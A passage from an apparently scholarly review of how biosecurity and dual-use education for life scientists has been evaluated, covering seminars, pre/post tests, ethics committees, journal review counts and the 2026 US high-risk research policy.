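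Some participants objected that people who obey rules are not the ones who would misuse science. That is true, but the proposed reviews, like the training, were meant for well-intentioned researchers. Nobody in the seminars explained how such researchers' work could contribute to a weapon, even to reject the idea. A short lesson could plausibly fill that gap.

A lesson would do much less about the pressure to publish. Participants said openly that papers and publicity bring in grants. One guessed that the mousepox researchers knew they probably shouldn't publish, but had put in too much work not to. Someone who reasons like this already sees the problem, and more information will not remove the incentive. The 2022 survey by Greene and colleagues suggests that this pressure remained.

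Some participants also had serious doubts about whether research could be judged objectively. One predicted that researchers would say their own work was of no concern even when anyone else could see that it was a concern. Another thought that a local committee could not give sensible advice at the planning stage, when many applications aren't yet obvious. A code of conduct that tells scientists to consider foreseeable misuse has the same problem, because they must still decide what is foreseeable. Dando and Rappert accepted that scientists would need "a great deal of convincing" on this point.

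Participants disagreed much more about publicity than about publication. Many who thought the mousepox paper belonged in a scientific journal were uneasy about the magazine article. Some feared public hysteria or a backlash against genetic research, while others thought silence would look like a cover-up. They cared about the consequences of releasing information, but tended to focus on how the public would react rather than on what a skilled reader might do with the paper.

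### Differences between countries

Before they took the seminars abroad, Rappert and Dando wrote down what they expected to hear in each country. They thought Dutch scientists would be more open to oversight than British ones, because Dutch science policy relies on consensus. They expected Americans to be more worried about bioterrorism and keener to spend money on countering it. They expected more scepticism in South Africa, where research budgets were small and health problems urgent. They reported openly that they were largely wrong about the Americans and the South Africans, which makes their account more credible.

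The Dutch prediction may have been right, but the organisers had little evidence to test it. Although the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences endorsed the project and helped with contacts, they arranged only four of the eight or more seminars they had planned, and low interest in the subject was one likely reason. In two of the four, people had misgivings about publishing the mousepox work. Only three of 24 UK seminars had more than one member of staff raise such doubts early on.

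The seven South African seminars took place over two weeks in May 2006 and had 249 participants. Two groups overwhelmingly welcomed the proposed controls and three overwhelmingly rejected them. Each group came from a single institution, so an early speaker or a local grievance could have swayed the whole group. A survey that averaged the answers would have made South African opinion look moderate.

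The 12 American seminars are the most informative for anyone planning a course, because participants there knew more about biosecurity policy but held broadly the same opinions as those elsewhere. Usually several people in the room could add facts of their own. Many participants complained that biodefence money came at the expense of other health research. This suggests that knowing about the problem is not enough to make scientists favour restraint.

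Another possible explanation is the American scientists' professional interest in continuing the work, since nearly all their institutions received biodefence funding. This interest may have counteracted any caution that their knowledge encouraged.

### No measure of change

Rappert and colleagues conclude that the seminars were an effective way of raising awareness. This must have been true in the narrow sense that everyone who paid attention had heard of the mousepox experiment by the end of the hour. The organisers did not measure whether participants remembered it, changed their minds or later did anything differently. They designed the sessions to start a discussion and did not follow up individual participants.

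Even as a record of opinion, the transcripts are incomplete. In some sessions many participants never spoke, and they may not have agreed with those who did. Senior people also often lead discussions in university departments. A doctoral student who thought the mousepox paper should not have been published would have had to say so in front of people who could affect her career.

The counts in the table are also rough. They show how often people made an argument, which depends on what the organisers asked, and the organisers kept changing their slides. They dropped questions that produced little discussion and added others to probe the answers they had come to expect. This made the seminars livelier, but it means the counts from earlier and later sessions are not directly comparable.

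The two men who ran the seminars also analysed them. Each read the transcripts independently, which offers some protection against one person's misreading but not against assumptions they shared. For example, they never directly asked whether participants considered bioterrorism a major threat. They inferred the answer from what participants said, and partly from how seldom they mentioned bioterrorism. But scientists answering questions about publication may have had no reason to bring it up.

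Organisers could easily have tested participants before and after a seminar with two or three questions on a card. Private written answers would also have included the people who said nothing in the seminar. Finding out whether anyone later raised a concern about a project would have been much harder.

The main finding, that few of these scientists had considered misuse, holds despite most of these problems. Organisers saw it in session after session, and the surveys described earlier also support it. It surprised the organisers, so they probably didn't steer participants towards it.

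### Who defined the problem

Some participants suspected that the seminars were an attempt to win them over. This was rare in Britain, where people questioned the organisers' aims in only two sessions, but they did so in five of the seven South African sessions. In the three most critical South African groups, participants described bioterrorism as an American preoccupation and treated the visitors as its agents.

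The organisers wanted scientists to help prevent misuse, and they expected some objections to fade as scientists thought the subject through. They compared the seminar transcripts with the views of two imaginary types of scientist. The "security conscious" type believes that the threat is real, that the life sciences add to it, and that reviews should and could work. The "classic open science" type rejects all of this. Most of the scientists' arguments resembled those of the second type.

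Dando and Rappert acknowledge that people can hold mixed views, but the comparison makes opposition to controls look like a failure to appreciate the danger. A scientist could know the mousepox work well, take the threat seriously and still conclude that a national committee would do more harm than good.

Research supported some of the participants' arguments. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* criticises policy discussions for assuming that outsiders could readily turn published science into weapons. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working alongside others and can't get from an article. Past weapons programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq also needed different teams to cooperate at each stage, from research to large-scale production, and organisational problems held them back. So scientists in the seminars had a reasonable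 point about the threat when they said that published work is hard to reproduce. Publication may still be risky, though, because a capable state or an experienced group may have the skills.

The same article objects to treating dual use as an ethical dilemma for the individual researcher. The mousepox questions encouraged this view by focusing on what one team should have done. Funders and governments also shape what gets studied, as some participants pointed out when they complained about biodefence spending.

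The organisers could reply that somebody had to introduce the subject, because most scientists would not have raised it themselves. They withheld their opinions, rewrote their slides in response to what they heard, and conceded that several objections were hard to dismiss. That is a good defence against the charge that they told people what to think, but it is less convincing on the choice of topics, because they picked the cases and supplied nearly all the facts. Rappert and colleagues admit that their interventions could strongly affect the discussion, and that a relevant point often went unmentioned if no participant thought of it.

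A British professor who had hosted a seminar for staff asked for another, this time mostly for first-year biology students. The students leaned clearly towards limiting publication, giving up some lines of research and imposing oversight. Perhaps they saw the danger more clearly because they had no papers or grants at stake. They may also have deferred to the two visiting experts, whose questions were designed to challenge sceptical professors and gave receptive students little to disagree with. If the course had been judged by a test of attitudes at the end of the hour, the result would have been the same under either explanation.

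The organisers later turned the seminar into a role-play that lecturers could run without them, partly because visiting one department at a time reached too few people. Each player received a character, such as an eminent professor, a police officer or a science reporter, so that the discussion would include views the class might not hold. Twenty-two people tried it at an American university and liked it, although some found it hard to defend opinions they disagreed with. Even when playing a part, young graduate students were reluctant to assert themselves in front of confident professors.

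## Questionnaires and tests given before and after courses

The organisers of the dual-use seminars could have tested participants with a few questions on a card. Later courses did use questionnaires, usually only at the end but occasionally at the start too. Mancini's thesis collects results from Europe, Pakistan, North Africa, the Middle East and former Soviet states, and from countries he does not name because of the terms of his work for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Students almost always liked the courses. Fewer thought they had learned much about dual-use research, and in the one large project that tested students before and after, they did no better the second time.

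Most of the numbers come from two projects. In 2012 a European network of universities ran seven seminars for 268 students in six countries. In 2014 a second project, also funded by the European Union, reached 527 students at nine seminars in seven countries, including Ukraine, Jordan and Pakistan, and 453 of them filled in a questionnaire. Neither project sampled students evenly. One class in Granada supplied 101 of the 180 replies to the first project's main questionnaire, and two Pakistani universities supplied 210 of the 453 replies in the second.

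### What students thought of the courses

Before either project began, Mancini and Revill tried out teaching material at universities around Europe. Students and staff generally knew little about biosecurity, but they seemed interested and readily debated how to balance security against openness in research.

In the later questionnaires, 161 of the 180 students in the European network (89%) found the topics quite or very interesting, and 91% would have recommended the seminar to other students. In the seven-country project, 89% agreed that the overall quality was high. Every student in a smaller course in one of the unnamed countries was satisfied.

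Professors who taught the subject told Mancini that students were not always keen at first, and one said that students did not initially understand what it was about. Several thought the way of teaching mattered more than the topic, and that students paid attention once they saw how it affected them, for example because careless laboratory work could make them ill. One professor said that a new master's degree in biosafety and biosecurity had drawn almost 200 applications. This is better evidence of interest than a feedback form, because applying for a degree takes more commitment than ticking "very interesting" after a lecture.

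Nearly every course in the thesis received high satisfaction scores, including those whose students did poorly on tests, so the scores don't separate good courses from merely pleasant ones. High satisfaction is still useful to an organiser, because bored students are unlikely to come back or recommend the course to friends.

### What students thought they had learned

In the seven-country project, 56% of the 453 students said they had learned about dual use, misuse and security issues. That is low for seminars whose main purpose, according to UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, was to raise awareness of dual-use concerns in biotechnology. Many of the students who praised the seminar's quality evidently did not feel it had taught them its main subject. Some may have known the subject already, since 60% said they had prior knowledge of the potential hostile use of the life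 sciences.

Students in the European network rated their learning topic by topic. About 85% thought they understood the history of biological weapons better, and about three-quarters said the same of the dual-use problem. 60% said it of the tools and policies of biosecurity, which was the part about what to do.

Self-ratings elsewhere also fall as the questions become more practical. In the unnamed country where every student was satisfied, 80% strongly agreed that they knew a three-part model of risk management (assessment, mitigation and performance), but only 27% strongly agreed that they felt confident using it. *Practice and experience in the teaching system of clinical pharmacy laboratory*, a Chinese review of laboratory teaching, reports on biosafety training for 38 students. Twenty-five reported much greater awareness of biosafety, 21 said they strictly followed the daily rules, and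 eight thought they could handle an emergency perfectly, though that is a high standard.

A self-rating can still be badly wrong, because people who know little about a subject are poor judges of how much they don't know. The people who reply may also be the ones who learned the most from the course. *Sustainable Laboratory Capacity Building After the 2014 Ebola Outbreak* reports that laboratory leaders' average rating of their understanding of biological risk management rose from 2 to 4 after training in Guinea, but only four of the eleven leaders who attended answered.

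### Tests before and after

The seven-country project gave students the same two multiple-choice questions before and after the seminar. Fewer students answered each question correctly the second time.

| Question | Correct before | Correct after | Blank before | Blank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does laboratory biosafety refer to? | 287 (63%) | 220 (49%) | 1 | 13 |
| Which statement about laboratory biosecurity is not true? | 212 (47%) | 200 (44%) | 4 | 29 |

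For the biosecurity question, students had to find the one false statement among four. Three described measures against theft, unauthorised access or intentional release. The false one described policies that require scientists to consider the ethical, social and legal implications of their work. Such policies belong to a broader idea of biosecurity than protecting a laboratory.

The share of correct answers fell from 46.8% to 44.2%, or about 2.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. If the two sets of answers had come from separate random groups of 453 people, the standard error of the difference would be

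√(0.468 × 0.532 ÷ 453 + 0.442 × 0.558 ÷ 453) ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about 6.5 points. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a fall of nine points to a rise of four, and no gain is detectable.

The same students answered both times, so a better calculation would compare the number who switched from right to wrong with the number who switched the other way, but Mancini gives only the totals. That calculation would probably narrow the margin, but the result would still be a fall.

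The fall in correct answers is probably due to more students skipping the question: four did so before the seminar and 29 afterwards. Among those who answered, about 47% were right each time (a few students ticked more than one option, so the figure is approximate). The seminars don't seem to have changed what students knew on this point, and some students seem to have grown tired of filling in forms.

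The number of students who chose the correct answer on biosafety, preventing accidental exposure or release, fell by 67, or about 15 percentage points. That drop is much larger than chance would explain, and blank answers cannot explain it either, because only 12 more students left the question blank.

Mancini's explanation is that the seminars introduced students to the term "biosecurity", which most had probably not known, and that some then confused it with biosafety. The wrong answers partly support this. After the seminars, more students thought that biosafety meant preventing deliberate misuse (157, up from 112) or preventing theft and loss (87, up from 45). But fewer thought it meant preventing unauthorised access (93, down from 134), which is also a biosecurity measure, so confusion between the terms can't fully explain the results.

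He adds that the confusion might even be a good sign, since introducing biosecurity was one of the aims. People do sometimes get worse at something before they get better, but fewer of these students could define biosafety after the seminar than before it. They had no further session in which to sort out the two words, and nobody tested them again.

He also argues, more reasonably, that the questions did not fit the seminars well. The project's partners taught in different languages and formats, and most did not cover laboratory biosafety. This mismatch explains a lack of improvement better than it explains a fall in scores.

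Longer courses for smaller groups have done better. *Strengthening Biorisk Management Capacities in Burkina Faso* reports on a five-day course for 15 people responsible for biosafety and biosecurity at the country's main laboratories for dangerous pathogens. Scores ranged from 33% to 89% before the course and from 80% to 100% afterwards. The trainees were chosen because biosafety was already their job, they had a week rather than an afternoon, and the test presumably covered what the course had taught. It is hard to say which of these contributed most to the improvement.

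### From a definition to an unfamiliar case

After five of the European seminars, the organisers asked students what "dual-use" meant in the life sciences, and 150 of 171 (88%) correctly chose the possibility of applying them for both peaceful and hostile purposes. Students might have guessed this from the term alone, because the wrong options referred to uncertain results, unexpectedly good results and the "ambiguity" of science, and only the right one mentioned two kinds of use. Some may also have known the answer beforehand, since 70% of students in the network said they already knew something about the hostile use of the life sciences. The organisers didn't ask the question before the seminars, so the result doesn't show how much students learned from them.

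A question that was harder to guess produced a weaker result. Only 78 of the 171 correctly named the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as the first international treaty to prohibit the use of biological weapons, while 36 chose the Biological Weapons Convention. (Mancini's table does not account for another 46 students.)

The organisers also asked students whether, after the seminar, they thought some aspects of the research they studied could present a dual-use issue. Only 48 of 180 said yes (27%, although the thesis text gives 24%), and 118 said no. These were mostly the same students who had done well on the definition.

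Many of the students who said no may have been right, so their answers don't necessarily show that they had learned a phrase they could not use. About three-quarters of the network's students were undergraduates, and much of biology would be of little use to an attacker. Mancini points out that the question shows only whether a student considers the possibility of dual-use issues in their field, not whether the field really has them. A better test would describe several research projects, some worrying and some harmless, and compare students' judgements with those of specialists.

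Judging a case takes several steps beyond knowing a definition. Leila, the hypothetical doctoral student with the opiate-making yeast, first has to notice that her strain lets someone else do something new. Then she has to work out what that person would still lack, whether her published method would supply it, and whether the benefit to makers of painkillers is worth the risk. She can't look up the answers in the textbook, because it was written before her strain existed.

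Thirteen students at a veterinary university in one of the unnamed countries took a formal exam after attending a course based on Sandia's teaching materials. Their marks dropped quickly as the questions moved from recall to explanation and application. All of them could tell biosafety from biosecurity in a true-or-false question and list the five categories of measures that reduce biological risk. When they had to explain the advantages and disadvantages of one category, only half earned more than half the marks. The last task was to work out from a picture of a respirator mask which routes of infection it would block. Only a quarter earned more than half the marks, because most remembered that the mask protects against breathing something in but forgot that it also keeps things out of the mouth.

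In another country, students taught from the same materials rated their own knowledge instead of sitting an exam. All 14 who answered agreed that they knew which protective equipment suited which setting. The two groups were different people answering different questions, so the gap between their results proves little. It is still a good reason to test the second group as well, for example with a question about a picture of a mask.

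One professor told Mancini that students had never heard of dual use at the start of the course, and by the exam could answer a basic question about it. In the rest of the course, the professor tested students on cases they hadn't seen in class. But there were too few dual-use examples for both teaching and testing, so students could only retell the one story they had heard. They were aware of the issue, but the professor doubted that this would prepare them for a real case: "I'm afraid it wouldn't be enough." The professor blamed the teaching rather than the students, which seems right, and course designers could supply more worked cases.

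A distance-learning module for 25 master's students in neuroscience came closer to testing judgement. Students wrote a 1,000-word essay on one of two topics: their country's position on the chemical and biological weapons treaties, or a case with potential dual or military use and ways to prevent its misuse. Twenty chose the treaties and five chose the case. Mancini takes this as confirmation that students find it hard to move from facts to judgement, but they may have chosen the treaties because that topic was easier to look up. The five who chose the case averaged 84 out of 100 for critical thinking, against 78 for the others, though they were probably already among the more confident students.

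### Attitudes

The questionnaires provide even less evidence on whether students' attitudes changed, because the organisers asked about attitudes only afterwards. Some comments are encouraging. One student in the European network wrote about needing to think constantly about the subjects of research and to form an independent moral opinion. In the seven-country project, students could tick several important things to remember about dual use, and 49% of the ticks went to a statement that is easy to agree with, that life scientists should be aware of the social, ethical and legal implications of their work. At the American university that Greene and colleagues surveyed, most scientists felt responsible for considering misuse, although most had no training on it.

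The professor who worried about awareness also held debates on whether to publish research that someone could misuse. In every debate, most students favoured publication. As with the scientists in Rappert and Dando's seminars, this doesn't show that they had ignored the risks, so counting how many students switched to favouring secrecy would be a poor measure of success. Teachers could learn more by recording students' reasons before and after a debate and checking whether the later reasons dealt with the specific case.

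### Comparison groups, timing and who did the marking

None of the projects in the thesis compared trained students with similar students who had not yet taken the course. The lack of a comparison group matters less for a five-day course with a large gain on specialised material, as in Burkina Faso, because laboratory staff are unlikely to learn that much in a week by other means. It matters more for small changes in general awareness, and a good deal when people answer the same questions twice. The projects could have avoided this repetition with almost no extra work by randomly assigning half of a class to take the test before the seminar and the other half to take it afterwards.

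Students also usually filled in the questionnaires at the end of the seminar, so the results probably overstate what they would remember the following year.

Surveying people longer after a course creates a different problem, because fewer of them reply. *Measuring training effectiveness of laboratory biosafety program*, a follow-up of trainees from an African training centre, analysed replies from 81 of 402 people who had taken a biosafety course. These trainees reported that good safety practice in their laboratories, as measured by the survey's questions, had risen from 50% to 84%. If the other 321 had seen no change, the average gain across all 402 would be about seven percentage points instead of 34.

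The people who taught the courses also evaluated them. Mancini coordinated the European network, helped teach six of its seven seminars, wrote its survey of course contents and, with another researcher, marked essays in the neuroscience module. He acknowledges his lack of detachment as a problem of the thesis, and says that the groups he studied do not represent students in general. He also published the falling scores, which someone intent on promoting the courses could have left out. The risk of bias is greater in his interpretation of the scores, because he called the fall a possible "positive outcome" when a rise would have counted as learning.

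*Biosafety and Biosecurity Challenges Facing Veterinary Diagnostic Laboratories in Lower-Middle Income Countries* describes workshops in Thailand where trainees defined biosafety and biosecurity in their own words before and after the training. Guessing is much harder on this kind of test than on a multiple-choice one. But a facilitator marked the answers, and a marker can be more generous with a written definition than with a multiple-choice answer. Shuffling the two sets of papers together, so that the marker can't tell which came first, would stop any generosity from favouring the later answers.

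### Team-based learning and other active formats

Since about 2012, organisers have tried to make students do more than listen. Novossiolova's *Biological Security Education Handbook* (2016) sets out a two-hour team-based learning session. Students take a test on their reading, first alone and then in teams of five to seven, and may challenge the official answers if they can give a reason. Most of the remaining time goes to two exercises in which every team works on the same problem, commits to a choice and defends it. In the first exercise, the teams reveal their choices at the same time so that they can't copy one another.

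These exercises are close to what the worried professor was missing, because students have to apply the reading to a situation and justify their decision. Novossiolova wrote the first exercise so that no answer stands out as the only correct one. That suits a subject on which experts disagree, but it leaves the most valuable part of the session with no obvious score. The quiz on the reading does produce a score, but students take it before most of the discussion.

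The handbook lists ten seminars that used all or part of this format between 2012 and 2015, for about 500 people in places from Tajikistan to Rhode Island. It describes the feedback, which is again a measure of reaction, as "generally positive".

*Meeting the challenge of teaching bioethics* reports scores from a neighbouring subject, medical ethics, in which trainee paediatricians took ten team-based sessions over three years. They averaged 72% on the individual tests and 89% on the team tests. This difference doesn't show that they learned from discussion, because teams would score higher even if discussion taught them nothing. If each member of a team of five had a 72% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of the others, and the team went with the majority, it would average 86%. A team of seven would average 90%. Real teammates tend to get the same hard questions wrong,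 which would lower these figures, but they can also defer to whoever clearly knows the answer, which would raise them. The teachers would have to test individuals alone again at the end to find out whether they had learned anything from the discussion.

Other organisers have used podcasts, museum exhibits and cartoons. One cartoon, *Education and Awareness-Raising 2*, is aimed at teachers and suggests making classes livelier through role play or by having students apply veterinary research guidelines to a case study. Such advice is sensible and draws on good general evidence about active learning, but tests of whether it works for biosecurity are much harder to find.

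Ibbotson, Moore and Shang (2025), in *Biosecurity school workshops*, tried an active format on pupils in the last two years of an English secondary school. The voluntary workshops mixed university-style lectures with references to popular culture, and began and ended with pupils recalling what they knew. Average understanding rose from 1.5 to 8, and every pupil enjoyed the workshops. The presentation omits how the organisers measured understanding and how many pupils took part, so the size of the gain is hard to interpret. 80% of pupils said they had been reading around the subject, and half had watched related films. These results are more interesting because they concern what pupils did outside the classroom, although pupils who volunteer for biosecurity workshops may be the sort who read about it anyway.

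Organisers have had little help in choosing between formats. London Metropolitan University's *"Major improvement" needed in biosecurity education of life scientists, say experts* (2022) describes a survey that drew 26 replies about projects around the world, and reports that no earlier work had analysed their different approaches. Data for a rough comparison may already exist. Novossiolova's list of team-based sessions includes at least three seminars from the seven-country project, held in Jordan, Ukraine and Moldova. These three supplied 175 of the 453 questionnaires. Mancini pooled all the answers, so his tables don't show whether students in these seminars confused biosafety and biosecurity less often than the other students did. Separating the results by seminar would give a first indication, although the classes also differed in language, teacher and experience.

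## Evidence on reporting and other behaviour

Few organisers of biosecurity courses tracked what their students did at work afterwards, so most of the evidence on behaviour comes from records that committees, funders and journals keep for other purposes. Those records show that people flag very little research as worrying. They do not distinguish scientists who had taken a course from those who had not, so they do not show whether training affected reporting. The closest evidence of a link comes from scientists' own accounts. For example, ten people at US national laboratories said that training had contributed to their discussing dual-use research with managers or colleagues.

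### What scientists can report, and to whom

A scientist might report a laboratory accident, a project of her own that others could misuse, or a suspicion that someone is misusing materials or knowledge. These reports usually go to different people, and a scientist may know where to take one kind but not another.

In its 2007 code of conduct for biosecurity, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences asks scientists to report any finding or suspicion of misuse directly to the responsible people. It also asks institutions to take whistleblowers seriously and make sure they do not suffer for speaking up. The second request matters as much as the first, because a scientist who expects to lose her job for reporting will probably keep quiet. But the code is voluntary, and scientists can follow it only if they know who the responsible people are.

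The Netherlands Biosecurity Office developed the Dual-Use Quickscan, a set of fifteen yes-or-no questions that scientists can use to assess their own projects. The questions cover the organism, the knowledge and techniques involved, and the consequences of misuse. The answers indicate whether the work may have dual-use potential, and the researcher can then discuss them with a biosafety adviser. This should help people who would not otherwise recognise a problem. But a researcher can complete the scan and tell nobody, so the number of completed scans would not measure reporting.

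American scientists can also report a suspicion to the FBI, which has a weapons of mass destruction coordinator in each field office. The coordinators have visited universities and amateur biology groups, and the FBI has supported the iGEM student competition, partly so that biologists would know whom to call. People are probably more willing to call someone they have met. To find out whether the visits worked, the FBI would have to compare calls from laboratories it had visited with calls from similar laboratories it had not, and check how many were worth making.

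### Cases before German ethics committees

Some of the most detailed records come from Germany, where universities and institutes have set up committees for ethics in security-relevant research. Security-relevant research is any work that someone could misuse to harm people, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence, so the committees deal with engineering as well as virus research. They advise researchers, who remain responsible for the decision. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, count at least 122 such committees, which advise more than 300 institutions.

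Between 2016 and 2023 the committees discussed at least 124 cases, about 15 a year for the whole country, and advised outright against nine. The true number of cases is higher, because many institutions don't answer the surveys that collect these figures. For 2022 and 2023, 72 of 142 contact persons replied, and their institutions had 59 of the 122 committees. All 30 cases in that survey came from 11 committees, so most of the 59 seem to have had no case to report in two years.

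Contact persons named the field for 15 of the 30 cases, and only seven of those were in biology. The two projects that committees advised against entirely were an arms collaboration in energy research and a project with Chinese partners known to work with the Chinese military. The total of 124 is therefore a poor guide to how often German biologists report a biosecurity concern.

The committees' advice is more informative than the totals, because it suggests that a researcher who submits a project may well get specific advice to change it. In one case, the committee advised researchers working with potentially pandemic pathogens to bring risky results back to it before publishing them. Committees also recommended using stricter containment than the state authority required, limiting publication, and not creating previously undescribed pathogen variants. The survey didn't ask whether researchers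 followed the advice.

Many researchers may not submit projects because they have never heard of the committee. On a scale from 0 to 100, contact persons rated their committee's visibility within the institution below 50 on average, and a quarter rated it below 30. Only 14 of the 72 knew of any teaching on the subject at their institution, and 24 said it offered staff training. DFG and Leopoldina's *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung* is a newer guide for the committees from Germany's main research funder and its national academy. It contains questions for assessing a project, ways to reduce its risks and model statutes revised in December 2025. The guide may make the committees more consistent, but it won't help with projects that researchers don't submit.

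The survey asked about both staff training and cases, so researchers could use it to compare institutions that train their staff with those that do not. This comparison would probably make training look more effective than it is, since an institution with a large virology department is likely both to train more people and to have more cases. A fairer study would follow each institution from before it introduced training to a few years afterwards, alongside similar institutions that never introduced it.

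### Journal, funder and government reviews

Journals and funders screen work that scientists have already chosen to submit, so their records mostly show what editors and reviewers noticed. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* compiles several counts from these records, including one from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research.

| Who reviewed the work | Period | Work reviewed | Flagged | What followed |
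|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals | After 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | Extra biosecurity review |
| Nature Publishing Group | 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | None rejected for this reason |
| Wellcome Trust, a British research charity | Up to the end of 2006 | Grant proposals | 3 | None judged a concern on balance |
| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | Grant applications | 2 | Both turned down on scientific merit |
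| NIH, projects it funded elsewhere | Early 2012 | 381 projects on high-consequence pathogens or toxins | 10 | Designated dual-use research of concern |
| NIH, projects in its own laboratories | Early 2012 | 404 projects on high-consequence pathogens or toxins | 0 | None |

Nature's journals flagged about one submission in 2,600. The microbiology journals flagged even fewer. The count for these journals is three, but the National Academies reported four modified manuscripts; the two figures may cover different periods or actions. With a count of three, one manuscript more or less changes the rate by a third.

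The NIH figures are more puzzling, because every project on the list involved a dangerous pathogen or toxin. If outside and in-house projects had been equally likely to receive the designation, the chance that all ten would be outside projects would have been less than one in a thousand. The NIH's own laboratories may have done safer work, or the people assessing the two groups may have judged similar work differently, in which case the count would depend partly on the assessors.

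Scientists sometimes hold results back. In 2013 a team described a new type of botulinum toxin that had no effective treatment. After consulting several US agencies, the researchers decided to withhold its genetic sequence until there was an antitoxin, and the journal agreed to publish the paper without it. With the engineered bird flu viruses, the pressure came from outside the research teams. The US advisory board (NSABB) recommended removing details from the two papers, then reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing new information. Nothing in Rappert's account of either case suggests that a course played a part. Most decisions to hold something back are probably much less public, like the ones American scientists described in the 2007 survey.

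### Why so few cases appear

There may be few cases because little research is dangerous, because scientists don't recognise dangerous research, or because they recognise it but don't report it. Training could help scientists recognise dangerous research and perhaps report it.

The first explanation, that there was little to find, is plausible because the US advisory board's definition of dual-use research of concern covers only work that someone could directly misapply, and most biology doesn't come close to meeting it. The board also expected only a "few" projects to qualify, but it based this on how little earlier reviews had flagged, so its expectation is not separate evidence. The surge in biodefence research after 2001 makes this explanation less likely.

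Some of Rappert's evidence favours the second explanation. The Australian mousepox researchers pointed out that earlier work by others, and later work of their own, also indicated how to make viruses more lethal, but hardly anyone paid attention. People seem to have recognised the famous experiment more readily than similar ones. Reviewers also usually examine one experiment at a time. Since each experiment tends to go only slightly beyond published work, someone can nearly always find an older paper that hinted at the danger. The recreation of the 1918 influenza virus, for example, followed a long line of funded research that reviewers could have examined years before the papers reached *Science* and *Nature* in 2005.

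Scientists can also miss a danger because they think only of harm to people. Greene and colleagues asked 17 of their respondents which potential targets of harm they had considered. Most had thought of the public, but far fewer of crops, livestock, wild species or physical materials, all of which the US definition covered. A plant scientist who thinks of biosecurity as protection against human disease could easily overlook the danger of a fungus that destroys wheat.

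The third explanation, that scientists hide their concerns, is the hardest to test because a scientist who hides a concern leaves the same record as one who never had it. But lead researchers have an obvious motive to hide concerns, because they have the most to lose from a delay, and most systems rely on them to make the first assessment of their own projects. A policy centre at the University of Maryland proposed independent review for this reason, and because so few scientists knew about misuse.

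Even when someone reports a project, reviewers may decide it is acceptable. Rappert argues that they usually assume research will bring benefits but want evidence of the risks. That evidence would have to cover what unknown attackers want and can do, which scientists and biosafety committees seldom know. His argument is a persuasive explanation of why reviewers so rarely reject anything, but it doesn't explain why Nature's journals flagged only 28 submissions, since a journal can flag a paper and still publish it.

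### Why more reports would not prove that training worked

As an invented example, suppose a university has 1,000 life science projects, 20 of which raise real concern. Researchers recognise 30% of the 20, or six projects, and report half of those, so the biosafety office gets three reports a year. The university then trains everyone, and recognition doubles to 60%. Researchers still report half of the projects they recognise, so the office gets six reports the next year.

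Chance could easily produce the same change. If nothing had improved and each of the nine reports was equally likely to fall in either year, a split at least as uneven as six and three would occur about half the time. To detect a doubling reliably by the usual statistical standards, the university would need about 23 reports in the first year and 46 in the second, which would take roughly 7,600 projects at these rates.

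A larger university would still have to rule out other reasons for the rise.

| What changed | Projects of concern | Recognised | Share of those reported | False alarms | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 30% | 50% | 0 | 3 |
| Training doubled recognition | 20 | 60% | 50% | 0 | 6 |
| A new form led people to report everything they recognised | 20 | 30% | 100% | 0 | 6 |
| Researchers took on more dangerous work | 40 | 30% | 50% | 0 | 6 |
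| Nervous researchers also reported harmless projects | 20 | 30% | 50% | 3 | 6 |
| Training doubled recognition, and researchers dropped half the worrying projects early | 10 | 60% | 50% | 0 | 3 |

The last row describes the best outcome, yet the number of reports doesn't change. An evaluator who looked only at the total would conclude that the course had failed. To tell these cases apart, evaluators would have to find out how many worrying projects there were, including unreported ones. For example, specialists could read a random sample of project descriptions without knowing which researchers had taken the course.

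### Attestations and audits in the United States

The US government now plans to audit projects in much this way. It revised its rules on dual-use research in 2024, but in May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The order called for new rules within months, but the magazine Reason (2025) reported that September that the deadlines had passed without any. The new rules came on 20 July 2026, when the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 policy.

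The new policy bans federal funding for research that is likely to have one of seven results, such as making an agent spread more easily or helping it resist treatment, if it could also do serious harm to society. A project that might have such a result needs approval from an independent review body. Before applying for funding, lead researchers must state in writing whether their project falls into either group. If a project already under way may now fall into either group, they must stop at once and notify their institution and the funder within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognise and report this, and their institutions, can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

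Institutions that receive federal life science funding also have to train researchers on these rules every year and keep a record of those who accept them. They have until mid-January 2027 to set this up. Funding agencies were due to issue detailed guidance by mid-November 2026, and the 2025 suspension lasts until the guidance and the new reviews are in place. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects are still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis.

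If reports rise in 2027, nobody will be able to credit the training alone, because the written statements and the penalties arrive at about the same time. Reports could also fall if scientists avoid anything that looks risky. In the article on Huxiu, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Marc Lipsitch of Stanford University, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

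The audits could be very useful for judging training. Each year the review body may check a random sample of up to 25% of the statements in which researchers said that their project raised no concern. Before its course, the invented university would have 997 projects with such a statement, 17 of which would be worrying. An audit of a quarter of the 997 would find about four of these if the auditors recognised every case, and they could then estimate the total missed. Results pooled from many universities could show whether researchers miss fewer cases after good training than after a set of slides. But the policy does not require the audits, and auditors may overlook the same things as the scientists.

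### Laboratory accidents

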